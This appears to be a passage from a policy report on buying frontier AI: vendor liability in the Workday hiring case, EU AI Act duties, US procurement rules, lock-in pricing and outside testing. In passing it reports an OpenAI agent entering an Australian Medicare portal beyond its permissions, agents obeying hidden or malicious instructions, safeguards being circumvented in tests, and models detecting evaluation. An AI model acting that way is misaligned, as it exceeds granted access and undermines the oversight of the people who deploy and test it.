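In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let the claim that it acted as an agent of employers proceed, according to the law firm Seyfarth. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes her decision partly to wanting to avoid loopholes in liability. If an employer could hand screening to a vendor that had no legal duty to applicants, an applicant might have nobody useful to sue.

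In her latest substantive ruling, on 22 June 2026, Lin went further under California's anti-discrimination law. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports that Workday had argued its liability must depend on its customers'. Lin replied that Workday would be directly liable for its own part in screening, even when the applicant and the employer are outside California. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

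Workday denies discriminating, and no court has decided whether it did, so Observer is wrong to state that its product violated age discrimination law. Workday's main defence is that its customers make the hiring decisions. It told ITPro that they "maintain full control of their hiring process". On 10 November 2026 it asked Judge Lin not to let applicants sue as a class, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday said that two companies had built the three disputed features, and that each customer switches them on and configures them.

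The plaintiffs reply that the same screening logic runs across employers, so a court can judge it once for everyone (Duane Morris, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*). Lin is due to hear the argument in March (Boursorama, *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*).

Both sides may be partly right, which makes it hard to assign responsibility in a supply chain. An employer may not know how the software scored an applicant, and Workday may not know how the employer used the score, so neither can fully explain a rejection to Mobley. Buyers may still face claims even though Mobley sued the vendor. The court has ordered Workday to hand over its customer list, and Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* warns employers of claims against them and of disputes with the vendor over who pays.

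### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties to providers and deployers before any harm occurs. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system "under its authority", so a buyer is normally a deployer. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or public benefits. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

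| Matter | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Writes instructions and documents the system's limits | Follows the instructions |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee and stop it | Assigns people who are able to do so |
| Logs | Keeps those it controls for at least six months | Does the same |
| Faults | Corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls the system and informs deployers | Stops using a dangerous system and tells the provider and the authorities |
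| Explanation | Supplies what a deployer needs to interpret the results | Explains the system's role in a decision to the person affected, in many cases |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the EU AI Act from 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the delay to the high-risk duties among the main changes. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and benefits. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

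The amendments also weakened the AI literacy duty. Since February 2025, providers and deployers of every kind of AI had been required to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that they must now only "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a given level. The European Parliament and Council reasoned, correctly, that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones most, but small organisations are also the least likely to have the skills already. The duty still extends to people who run a system on the buyer's behalf, so hiring a proxy operator does not remove it.

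A stricter rule requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The amendments did not change this wording, as the consolidated text in EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

A deployer without expertise can meet this rule for some systems. A caseworker who knows housing law, has time to check each draft and may reject it is probably competent to oversee letters. But the same caseworker could not tell that a screening system was overlooking one group of applicants, because that shows only in the statistics. The Act does not say how much competence is necessary, so some deployers will do only the paperwork. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams asked about oversight point to an organisation chart. Fines may not deter public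 bodies, since each member state decides how far the fines apply to them.

An inexperienced buyer can also become a provider by accident if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose. If the benefits office buys an ordinary chat subscription and uses it to assess who qualifies for support, the office could take on the provider's duties, including technical documentation and a formal assessment of whether the system complies.

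The original provider must then help by supplying documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer can do this with a sentence in its terms, and the buyers who most need the help are the most likely to overlook that sentence.

### Who pays

The contract usually determines whether the buyer or the vendor bears a loss. In 2025 the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic generally limited each company's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose the benefits office pays a vendor with such terms $60,000 a year, and a fault leads the office to underpay 400 households by $2,000 each. The office owes the households $800,000 and also has to pay to find them, but it can recover at most $60,000 from the vendor. It may recover nothing,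 because such terms also tend to exclude indirect losses.

These terms are common. TermScout, which rates contracts, reported in early 2025 that 88 percent of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 38 percent capped the customer's. Only 17 percent warranted that they complied with the relevant regulations. The figures cover contracts TermScout had collected and may not represent the whole market. Observer adds that vendors increasingly exclude important AI harms from contracts for agents, but gives no numbers. Several large developers promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but that promise doesn't cover a wrong decision about housing.

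A liability cap also gives the vendor less reason to be careful. In the earlier worked example, a vendor gained 30 by supplying an unsafe system at a price of 80. If its liability is capped at that price, the threat of paying deters it only when the buyer has at least a 37.5 percent chance of collecting. That chance will be far lower for rare or disputed failures. Vendors still have a fair argument for some limit, because they could not price unlimited liability into a cheap subscription.

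A contract's liability cap does not bind people who never signed it, so a successful claim like Mobley's could cost Workday far more than its customers' fees. From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive will make it easier for people to claim from the makers of defective software, including AI, without proving negligence. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, so it will help a patient harmed by faulty diagnostic software but probably not a family wrongly refused housing support.

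Insurance fills only part of the gap. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, had already drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI in several kinds of liability policy. Other policies cover AI but pay little. Preet Gill, a broker at Lockton, told the Financial Times in 2025 that a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $25,000 for AI losses.

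Buyers can also get specialist cover through Lloyd's of London, where the start-up Armilla began selling policies in 2025 that pay out when a model performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the model first, because an insurer can't tell whether performance has fallen without measuring it at the start. A buyer that has never evaluated its system will therefore find this cover harder to get, or will have to pay someone else for the evaluation.

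### Who finds out

People can't claim compensation for harm they don't know about. A vendor often has the best chance of noticing a fault because it hears from many customers, while each customer sees only its own problems. Staff on the Horizon helpline often told sub-postmasters who rang that nobody else was having problems. On a closed network, the buyer is better placed to notice faults, because the developer learns only what the buyer chooses to report.

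The people affected by an AI system's decisions usually know the least about it. There have been few lawsuits over AI in hiring, and Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that, according to experts, many applicants don't know when an employer has used it. Under the EU Act, a deployer will have to tell people when it uses certain high-risk systems to make decisions about them. The provider must report a defect to deployers and the authorities, but not to the people affected.

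The affected party may have no connection with the purchase. In August 2026 OpenAI found that its agent had entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. Australia had not bought the agent, so it had no contract under which to demand prompt notice and no control over the agent's permissions. OpenAI was best placed to explain what had happened, and it also decided when to do so.

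If a customer's agent had entered the portal, the news might have come later or not at all. The customer would need someone who reads the agent's logs and recognises an address it should not have visited. European data protection law gives an organisation 72 hours to report a serious breach of personal data to the regulator, starting only when the organisation becomes aware of the breach. A regulator can still penalise an organisation for failing to check for breaches, but only if it finds out.

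## What can contracts and procurement rules secure?

A buyer, unlike Australia in its dealings with OpenAI, has a contract and can use it to ask for notice, a right to test and a way to end the agreement. Public buyers also have procurement rules, which govern how officials spend public money and what they should ask of a vendor.

The main American rules for buying language models come from two offices. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI in April 2025. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, put a new contract clause into effect in October 2026. Together they offer the buyer some protection at every stage of a purchase, but each protection takes some skill to use:

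| Stage | Protection | What the buyer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | OMB urges agencies to specify the result they want | Say what a good result is and how to measure it |
| Market research | OMB asks for thorough research by a team from several professions | Know which products exist and what they can do |
| Selection | OMB encourages agencies to test products before they award a contract | Build a test and score it |
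| Award | OMB requires terms on data, intellectual property, privacy and lock-in | Foresee which rights the project will need |
| Supervision | GSA's clause gives rights to notice of changes, to test and to suspend | Judge whether a change matters, and work without the system |
| Exit | GSA's clause requires vendors to hand over data in open formats | Move instructions, test cases and staff to another system |

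### What went wrong in 13 purchases

GAO's April 2026 audit offers the best evidence on how agencies cope. It examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies (the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and GSA) and the 44 contracts and agreements behind them. Officials there and at the Department of Commerce described trouble in the same six areas: finding experts, securing data rights, getting through slow purchasing procedures, defining requirements, testing, and predicting costs. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they can't show how common each problem is. The contracts all predate M-25-22, so the audit doesn't test whether the memorandum works.

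Some buyers, like the Department of Veterans Affairs when it compared vendors for its claims system, lacked the skill to use a right they had, while others knew what they needed but had no right to it. FEMA wanted generative AI to help communities plan how to reduce damage from disasters. A new contract would have missed its deadlines, so FEMA used an existing one that didn't let it require the vendor to test the system after the award. In a second project, which used aerial images to assess damage, FEMA officials had not obtained certain data rights at the start, so they couldn't share the model's results with the state and federal partners who also respond to disasters.

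Such needs are hard to foresee. Officials on the Pentagon's Maven program held a two-day meeting of lawyers, managers and contracting staff on data rights alone, and said afterwards that they needed more training.

Following every step carefully also causes delay. Senior officials at Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time what the agency is buying is no longer new. If a buyer spent two years choosing a frontier model, the developer would probably have retired it by then.

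GAO also found that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned, and their policies did not require it. FEMA's staff never wrote down that the damage model confused different types of dwelling, so colleagues elsewhere in the country could have used the same contract without knowing about the problem. Officials at every agency said they had been left to work out on their own how to buy AI. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting lessons, including contract terms that had worked.

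### The American rules in force

M-25-22 tells agencies what to put in their contracts but leaves the wording to them. A second memorandum, M-26-04, was issued in December 2025 to carry out an executive order against "woke AI". It requires vendors to tell agencies how they built, trained and modified a language model, which is why agencies now receive system cards. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains that the memorandum bans no particular model. National security systems and models under free, open-source licences are exempt.

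GSA's clause provides actual contract wording. GSA published drafts in March and June 2026 and the final version on 28 September. The clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", a policy that GSA can use before it completes a formal regulation. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), a contractor must give 30 days' written notice before it adds or replaces a model, and must report security incidents that affect government data within 72 hours. It may not train models for other customers on government data without permission. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* adds that the government may run automated tests on the model and suspend its use at any time. The contractor must also report within seven days a change that materially weakens safeguards or makes the answers worse.

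An agency gets these terms even if it has no skilled negotiator. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the clause overrides the vendor's commercial terms, an override that a small agency could hardly have negotiated alone.

The 30-day deadline gives one person about 170 working hours, so an office that needs 250 hours to mark its test replies would have to assign two people full time. The seven-day rule helps only if the contractor knows that the answers have got worse. Anthropic took weeks to find the bugs that degraded Claude in 2025, and a reseller would have had to wait for Anthropic to tell it.

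Vendors objected most to duties that depend on another company. In comments on GSA's June draft, Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for other companies' models, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Nvidia complained that publishers of open models would take on duties for data they never see. BSA, a software industry group, argued that most of the duties concern things only the original developer controls.

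They have a point, since a small reseller has little more influence over OpenAI than the agency does. But if the company that signs the contract isn't responsible, the agency may have nobody to enforce it against. GSA compromised by keeping the main contractor responsible and passing duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data.

Critics outside the industry worry about how officials might use the clause. The right to test covers "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop she did not understand (*‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the firmer right to suspend a model, but thought an official could still use the vague wording to pressure a vendor. This fear is reasonable after the government's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the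 year. He also hoped somebody had prepared the officials who have to apply the clause.

### Europe and Canada

European public buyers can use model contract clauses for AI, which procurement experts drew up with the European Commission's support and revised in March 2025 to match the EU AI Act. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version requires the supplier to manage risks, keep logs, document the system and allow audits. The supplier must also help explain individual decisions, including which changes to the input would have produced a different result.

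The clauses are voluntary, but they have become more useful since the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027, because a city can use them to require now what the law will not require until then. But the supplier has to agree, and a developer selling ordinary chat subscriptions has little reason to renegotiate its terms for one city. The clauses also leave liability, payment and acceptance to the rest of the contract. The buyer has to fill in annexes on matters such as the system's purpose and required accuracy, and a buyer without expertise may well leave that to the supplier.

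Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires a federal department to complete a questionnaire before it uses a system to make or support decisions about people. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties, such as review by outside experts and a human making the final decision. A department with no AI specialists can answer most of the questions, because many concern the decision and the people it affects.

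The directive as issued was more ambitious about proprietary software than either the American or the European text. It required departments to obtain every released version of the software and keep the government's right to test it or let outsiders audit it. That is feasible for a program that calculates benefits. But a frontier developer that won't share its weights with the Pentagon is unlikely to give them to a Canadian pensions office, so the department can test these models only through the access the developer allows.

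### Purchases that escape the rules

Contracts and procurement rules can help only if somebody notices that a purchase is taking place. Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed fewer than 20 employees of seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025). They found that cities often acquire AI without going through the conventional procurement process. The sample is small, and cities that agree to discuss AI purchasing probably pay more attention to it than most.

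One reason is price. Public bodies usually reserve competition and legal review for expensive purchases, though a cheap system can do as much harm. A US federal employee can generally spend up to $15,000 on a government card without seeking competing offers. That buys 50 chat subscriptions for a year at $25 a month each, enough for a whole office to start pasting in applicants' files. A free trial may not count as a purchase at all. Staff can come to depend on it before anyone asks what the vendor does with the data, and the office then has to negotiate with a vendor that knows they depend on it.

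AI features that arrive inside other software are even harder to catch. GSA never wrote a requirement for the chatbot in its building-maintenance program, so it had no standard to judge the chatbot against. M-25-22 warns agencies about AI that vendors supply unasked and suggests requiring vendors to disclose it. But GSA's own clause does not apply if the language model is merely "incidental or ancillary" to the product, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The maintenance chatbot might well have been exempt. The exception is reasonable, because without it the clause would cover nearly every program with a writing assistant. The clause does cover document and productivity tools whose AI is a material feature, but the contracting officer still has to recognise which features matter.

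### The one-dollar deals

In August 2025, GSA arranged through its OneGov program for federal agencies to get ChatGPT or Claude for $1 per agency and Google's Gemini for 47 cents.

Garland (2026), in *The coming AI reckoning*, fears that the government will repeat its experience with Microsoft. In April 2025, the Department of Veterans Affairs signed a $930-million-a-year contract for Microsoft software, and he argues that agencies renew such contracts because they can't easily leave. Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, filed formal protests against the OneGov deals, calling them "100% designed to get people locked in". The deals generally covered chat products but not the API, which an agency needs to build tools that work with several vendors' models. GAO, which rules on such protests, dismissed them for lack of jurisdiction, so nobody decided whether Chaillan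 was right.

Supporters reply that people learn what AI is good for by using it. Geoffrey Sage, a procurement official at NASA, said in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* that the program had been "tremendous in order to really prove value". An agency whose staff have used three vendors' models for a year should write better requirements than one whose staff have only read marketing material. Central buying also saves agencies from negotiating separately. GSA claims that the AI deals saved $1.4 billion, or about $400 for each of 3.5 million employees, most of whom probably would not have had a subscription at full price.

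The economist Paul Klemperer analysed this kind of pricing in the 1980s. Vendors sell cheaply to win customers, then charge more once leaving has become expensive. Suppose the benefits office gets a $60,000 system free for a year, after which moving to an equally good rival would cost $100,000 in retraining, marking and new connections. If the office needs the system for four more years, the vendor can charge up to $25,000 a year more than the rival before leaving would save the office money. The office may then lose $100,000 after saving $60,000. If moving would cost only $40,000, the same offer leaves it at least $20,000 better off. A cheap trial is a good deal for a buyer that holds the cost of leaving below the discount, for instance by keeping its test cases and trying a second vendor.

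The first renewals don't yet seem to trap agencies. From October 2026 until the end of 2028, OpenAI offers them half off its usual price per token (a short fragment of text). FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that agencies need not commit to any spending. Anthropic followed with a 40 percent discount and no minimum purchase, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Competition between the two probably helped. But a percentage discount protects agencies only as long as the developer doesn't raise its usual price.

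Paying by the token also requires a new skill, because someone has to notice a jump in usage before the invoice arrives. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, the benefits office would pay $2,500 a year for 50,000 letters that use 10,000 tokens each. If an agent rereads the whole case file and uses 200,000 tokens per letter, the bill rises to $50,000. GSA still chose this kind of pricing for USAi, its own platform for trying several vendors' models, because it expected most employees to use the platform lightly.

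ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire* reports that in November GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, predicted "a significant slowdown" in federal use of AI as the introductory prices end. Such a slowdown would be evidence against strong lock-in, because it would show that agencies can cut back when prices rise. Lock-in would be more likely where agencies have built the model into their procedures, which they may not have done after only a year of using it for chat.

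### Rights the buyer can't use

A right to test, audit or leave may be worth little to a buyer who cannot exercise it. The worked example with safe and unsafe systems supports this for audits. In that example, a vendor gained by cutting safety unless it had at least a 37.5 percent chance of losing the sale. If every buyer's contract includes a right to audit, but only one buyer in ten uses it and its auditors catch 80 percent of unsafe systems, the vendor's chance of being caught on a given sale is 8 percent. That is well below 37.5 percent, so the vendor can sign the clause and still gain by cutting safety.

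The right to leave has a similar weakness. GSA's clause gives the government ownership of model versions customised for it, and requires the contractor to delete its copies when the contract ends unless told otherwise. But if the developer keeps the underlying model, the agency may own an adaptation that it can't run anywhere else. If the agency ends the contract because the contractor broke it, the clause limits what the contractor owes towards the cost of removing the system to 25 percent of the order. On a $60,000 order that is $15,000, a small part of the $100,000 in the example above.

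In some purchases that went better, the buyers mostly didn't need to understand a model. Vendors offered the Army targeting software for its new XM-30 combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army refused and began looking for cheaper licences. For USAi, GSA reused contract terms that had worked in earlier purchases and wrote language limiting what vendors can see of employees' conversations with the models. Maven's managers had found that they couldn't enforce vague contracts, so they wrote performance measures into the next ones, but they had built up a team of computer scientists and testers to help.

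A performance clause can help a buyer hold a supplier to account for a system the buyer didn't build, as Indiana's contract with IBM shows. In 2006 the state signed a ten-year contract, worth about $1.3 billion, for IBM to modernise and help run its welfare applications. Applicants complained of delays and wrongful refusals, and Indiana ended the contract in 2009. It could do so because it took back much of the work and kept one of IBM's subcontractors. The state later sued. The contract set targets for, among other things, how quickly IBM handled applications, and officials could count the late ones without knowing anything about the software. The state's highest court ruled in 2016 that IBM had seriously breached the contract. In 2017 a lower court awarded Indiana $128 million, less about $50 million that the state owed IBM. The award came eight years after the contract ended, which was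 too long for families who had lost their benefits to wait.

A buyer without AI expertise should therefore tie its rights to something its own staff can observe. The benefits office could have caseworkers mark 500 random letters each month, which takes about 42 hours, and reserve the right to end the contract without penalty if 16 or more are wrong. A system with an error rate of 2 percent would reach that number by chance in about one month in 20, so the contract might require two bad months in a row before the office can end it. A system with an error rate of 5 percent would reach it in about 98 percent of months. Caseworkers could do the marking, though a statistician should check the numbers before anyone signs. The marking would not reveal whether an agent obeys hidden instructions or whether a model disadvantages a small group of applicants. To find those faults, the office would need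 the right to test the system and someone able to do the testing.

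## Can outside expertise replace the buyer's own?

A buyer with nobody able to use its rights could rely on other people's expertise instead. Most airline passengers don't know what keeps the aircraft in the air, and learning aerodynamics wouldn't make them safer. They rely on regulators to approve the design, airlines to train the pilots, mechanics to inspect the parts, and investigators to study each crash. Flying by airliner is much safer than driving.

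The case for treating frontier AI in the same way is strong. If a thousand towns each test the same model, most will test it badly and they will repeat each other's work. One national laboratory could hire better people, get better access and look for rare faults that no town would find in a few hundred letters. Everyone relies on other people's knowledge of medicines, lifts and bridges, and a town that insisted on understanding everything it bought could buy very little.

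But a benefits office that uses a model on applicants' cases is more like the airline than the passenger. To get permission to operate even a certified Boeing, an American airline needs qualified people in certain posts, including directors of safety, operations and maintenance, and it has to train its crews. So even in aviation, buyers need expertise in using the product, though they can leave the design to others.

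### What certification depends on

Regulators can spend years examining an airliner because its design changes slowly and the manufacturer needs approval for major changes. Frontier models, and the instructions and filters around them, change so quickly that a certificate could be out of date by the time it was issued.

Aviation regulators also know a lot about how aircraft fail. They expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. That is too rare to measure in test flights, so engineers estimate how often each part fails and show that several would have to fail together. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Testers know the main ways a frontier model fails, such as inventing facts or obeying hidden instructions, but the model has no separate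 parts whose failure rates they could combine. Adding a second model as a checker helps less than adding a second engine, because the two models may have learned the same mistakes from similar text.

Regulators and manufacturers agree on many of the tests for aircraft. A wing must withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and everyone on board must be able to get out within 90 seconds using half the exits. AI has no comparable universal tests. Frontier models, unlike wings, can also sometimes detect that they are being tested.

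Inspectors need enough independence and knowledge to challenge the manufacturer, or they can miss serious dangers, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. The US aviation regulator lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, partly because they know the aircraft best. When it certified the MAX, it did not fully understand a new flight-control program that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. The program contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Outside evaluators of AI depend even more on the company they examine, which usually decides how much they can see.

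Finally, aviation learns from accidents and near misses. NASA runs a confidential scheme that receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The AI Incident Database records only a few hundred incidents a year. AI systems are so widely used that the low count must mostly reflect poor reporting, as when a caseworker corrects a wrong housing letter without reporting it.

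Frontier AI may meet more of these conditions in time. The US government began certifying aircraft and licensing pilots only after a 1926 law, more than 20 years after the first powered flight. For now, a buyer has to judge how much it can learn from the existing testers.

### Who tests frontier models, and for whom

| Substitute | What it examines | Who pays | Access | What a buyer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
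| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | British taxpayers | What developers agree to give, sometimes before release | Published findings; free testing software |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Security risks, including those of foreign models | American taxpayers | By agreement with developers; open weights without it | Reports on some models |
| USAi, run by GSA | Several vendors' models | The federal government | Mostly that of a customer | How the models compare, if the buyer is a federal agency |
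| Certificate for a company's AI management | Policies, responsibilities and risk procedures | The company | Its documents and staff | That the company has procedures |
| Certificate for an agent | The vendor's controls and the agent's behaviour in tests | The vendor | The agent itself | That the tested version passed |
| Audit required by law | Whether the developer follows its own safety plan | Usually the developer | Internal records | What the law makes public |
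| Evaluators inside the developer | The developer's models and conduct | Depends on the arrangement | Potentially the widest of all | What the evaluators may publish |

When the British government set up its institute in 2023, it said the institute would not declare any system safe. Its staff study questions such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. In December 2025 the institute reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. For one model this took experts more than seven hours, compared with about ten minutes for a model released six months earlier. Buyers can learn from this that safeguards can improve quickly, but that they shouldn't count on a model to refuse every dangerous request. The benefits office can't learn from it how often a model gets the rules on housing support wrong.

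The American centre sometimes answers questions that buyers have. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on the American frontier models the centre tested. A buyer choosing a model for an agent could use that result directly, although the models tested are now old.

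The centre's position is insecure. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, complains in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that the centre has no basis in statute and too little funding. Sharing experts means the public sector needs fewer of them, but it still has to hire some, and AI companies pay much more. Most federal employees can't earn more than $195,200 a year, and even senior officials are capped at $250,600, while the institute puts the median pay of software engineers at AI companies at over $500,000.

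USAi comes closer to what an ordinary buyer needs, because federal staff can try several models on their own kind of work. Towns and foreign ministries can't use it. Federal agencies share less knowledge than they could. GSA built an online repository for lessons about buying AI, but GAO found that the four agencies it audited, including GSA, were not ready to contribute.

Private certificates vary in what they cover. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under it. The auditor can confirm that a company assesses risks and assigns responsibility for them, but doesn't have to measure how often any model is wrong. AIUC-1, a private standard launched in 2025, is more relevant to buyers of agents because it requires regular tests of the agent itself. But a pass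 covers the agent only as the vendor set it up, not after a buyer gives it new permissions.

In 2025, legislators in Illinois and California debated requiring frontier developers to have an outside auditor check each year whether they were following their own safety plans. Such audits would make false promises riskier for developers. But these plans mainly concern catastrophes, so a developer could pass every audit and still sell a model that is bad at housing law.

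In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. These evaluators could see internal test results, failed safeguards and incidents that never reach a system card. Buyers will benefit only if the evaluators may publish bad news without the developer's permission and the developer can't replace them for doing so.

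### When the company under assessment pays

*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026), a ProPublica article, warns that AI adoption is following the same pattern as the earlier move to the cloud. US agencies rely on supposedly independent assessors to verify cloud companies' security claims, but ProPublica found that the companies pay these assessors, which creates a conflict of interest. The small federal office that is supposed to ensure cloud security was also an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort.

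A conflict of interest can badly distort assessments, though it doesn't prove that any particular one is wrong. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7 percent of readings for one pollutant were over the legal limit. When the researchers had the measurements repeated, the figure was 59 percent.

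For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had some readings checked, and later paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result does not show how much the source of the auditors' pay mattered by itself.

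Buyers of AI could copy much of this. A group of towns could pay into a fund, have the fund choose an evaluator, and pay a second evaluator to repeat a few of the tests. Taxpayer-funded institutes avoid the payment problem but have a milder version of the same conflict, because an institute that depends on a company for voluntary access may hesitate to embarrass that company.

### Why a safe model may be wrong for a buyer

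Even an honest and competent general test leaves a buyer with work to do. Suppose a laboratory finds that a model gets 1 percent of simple housing cases wrong and 10 percent of complicated ones. If nine-tenths of its test cases are simple, the overall error rate is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 percent.

A town where half the applicants have complicated cases would get

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 percent.

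The difference arises because the town has different applicants, not because the model or the laboratory made a mistake. The town can work out its own rate by counting its cases of each kind, but only if the laboratory publishes separate results for each kind rather than just the average.

This correction doesn't account for the town's own documents, instructions and permissions, or for a lack of staff to catch errors. A 2 percent error rate that is tolerable in drafts for a caseworker may be unacceptable in letters that go straight to applicants. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise notes that similar models can carry different risks at two banks, and that even a sound, accurate model is risky if a bank misuses it.

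### The nuclear rule

Nuclear operators buy in a lot of expertise, but British regulators don't let them hand over responsibility for safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains to its inspectors what to expect in ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024). The licensee, which is the company licensed to run a nuclear site, must be an intelligent customer for any contracted work that could affect nuclear safety. By ONR's definition, this means that it can:

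- understand where and when it needs work done
- specify the work
- understand and set suitable standards for it
- supervise and control it
- review, evaluate and accept the result.

The licensee's staff need to know enough to check the method, data and assumptions of the contractor's detailed analysis, understand its limits and challenge it, even if they couldn't do the analysis themselves. Other duties apply throughout the supply chain, but ONR treats being an intelligent customer as the licensee's job alone.

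Inspectors test this by asking the licensee to explain its decisions. Their questions carry over to frontier AI quite easily, although ONR did not write them for it:

| What a nuclear licensee must be able to show | What a benefits office might have to show |
|---|---|
| How it judges when it needs outside experts | Which parts of testing and running the model its staff can't do |
| How it arrived at the specification | Why it chose this task and this pass mark |
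| How it assessed the bids, and why the contractor suits the job | Which tests led it to this vendor |
| How it monitored the effect of the work on safety | Who checks live letters and the system's permissions |
| How it decided that the product was good enough | Why it accepted the system, and each update since |
| That it can lead the safety argument in front of the regulator | That it can defend its use of the system without the vendor in the room |

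The ability in the last row is the hardest to fake. A contractor may write much of a nuclear site's safety case, the documented argument that the site is safe. If the licensee's own people can't present that argument and answer questions about it, they probably don't understand it.

ONR lets a licensee count contractors as part of its own capability if it trains them, checks their competence and has them work under its arrangements, just as it does with employees. The licensee can't count the company that designed a new plant, however long that company stays involved. This suggests that an AI buyer could count a freelance engineer working under its direction as part of its own capability, but not the developer's forward-deployed engineer.

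The licensee must also plan for losing staff, especially where only one person has a skill. Its board needs training too, because ONR regards the board as the ultimate intelligent customer. ONR lists cases where decisions about contractors contributed directly to problems, including reactor construction at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion.

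Few AI purchases could contaminate a region, as a nuclear accident could. ONR allows for differences in risk by letting a licensee supervise work less closely when it matters less for safety. The benefits office can do the same for a tool that tidies up meeting minutes.

### What bank supervisors expect

Banks have long bought models that estimate credit risk or value investments, often from vendors that keep the code secret. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on such models. The Federal Reserve's copy is known as SR 11-7.

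OCC (2011) expected banks to validate their own use of a vendor's product. The vendor should explain the design, supply test results and state the model's limits. The bank should then monitor the model against its own outcomes. If it couldn't see the code, it could vary the inputs and watch how the outputs changed, or compare the outputs with another model's. The benefits office could likewise change one fact in an application, such as the rent, and check that the answer changes only when the rules require it. OCC also wanted banks to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible, in case they lost the vendor.

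On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with a less strict text, aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies still consider it important that someone inside or outside the bank validates a vendor's model. But they dropped the advice about in-house knowledge from the section on vendors, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

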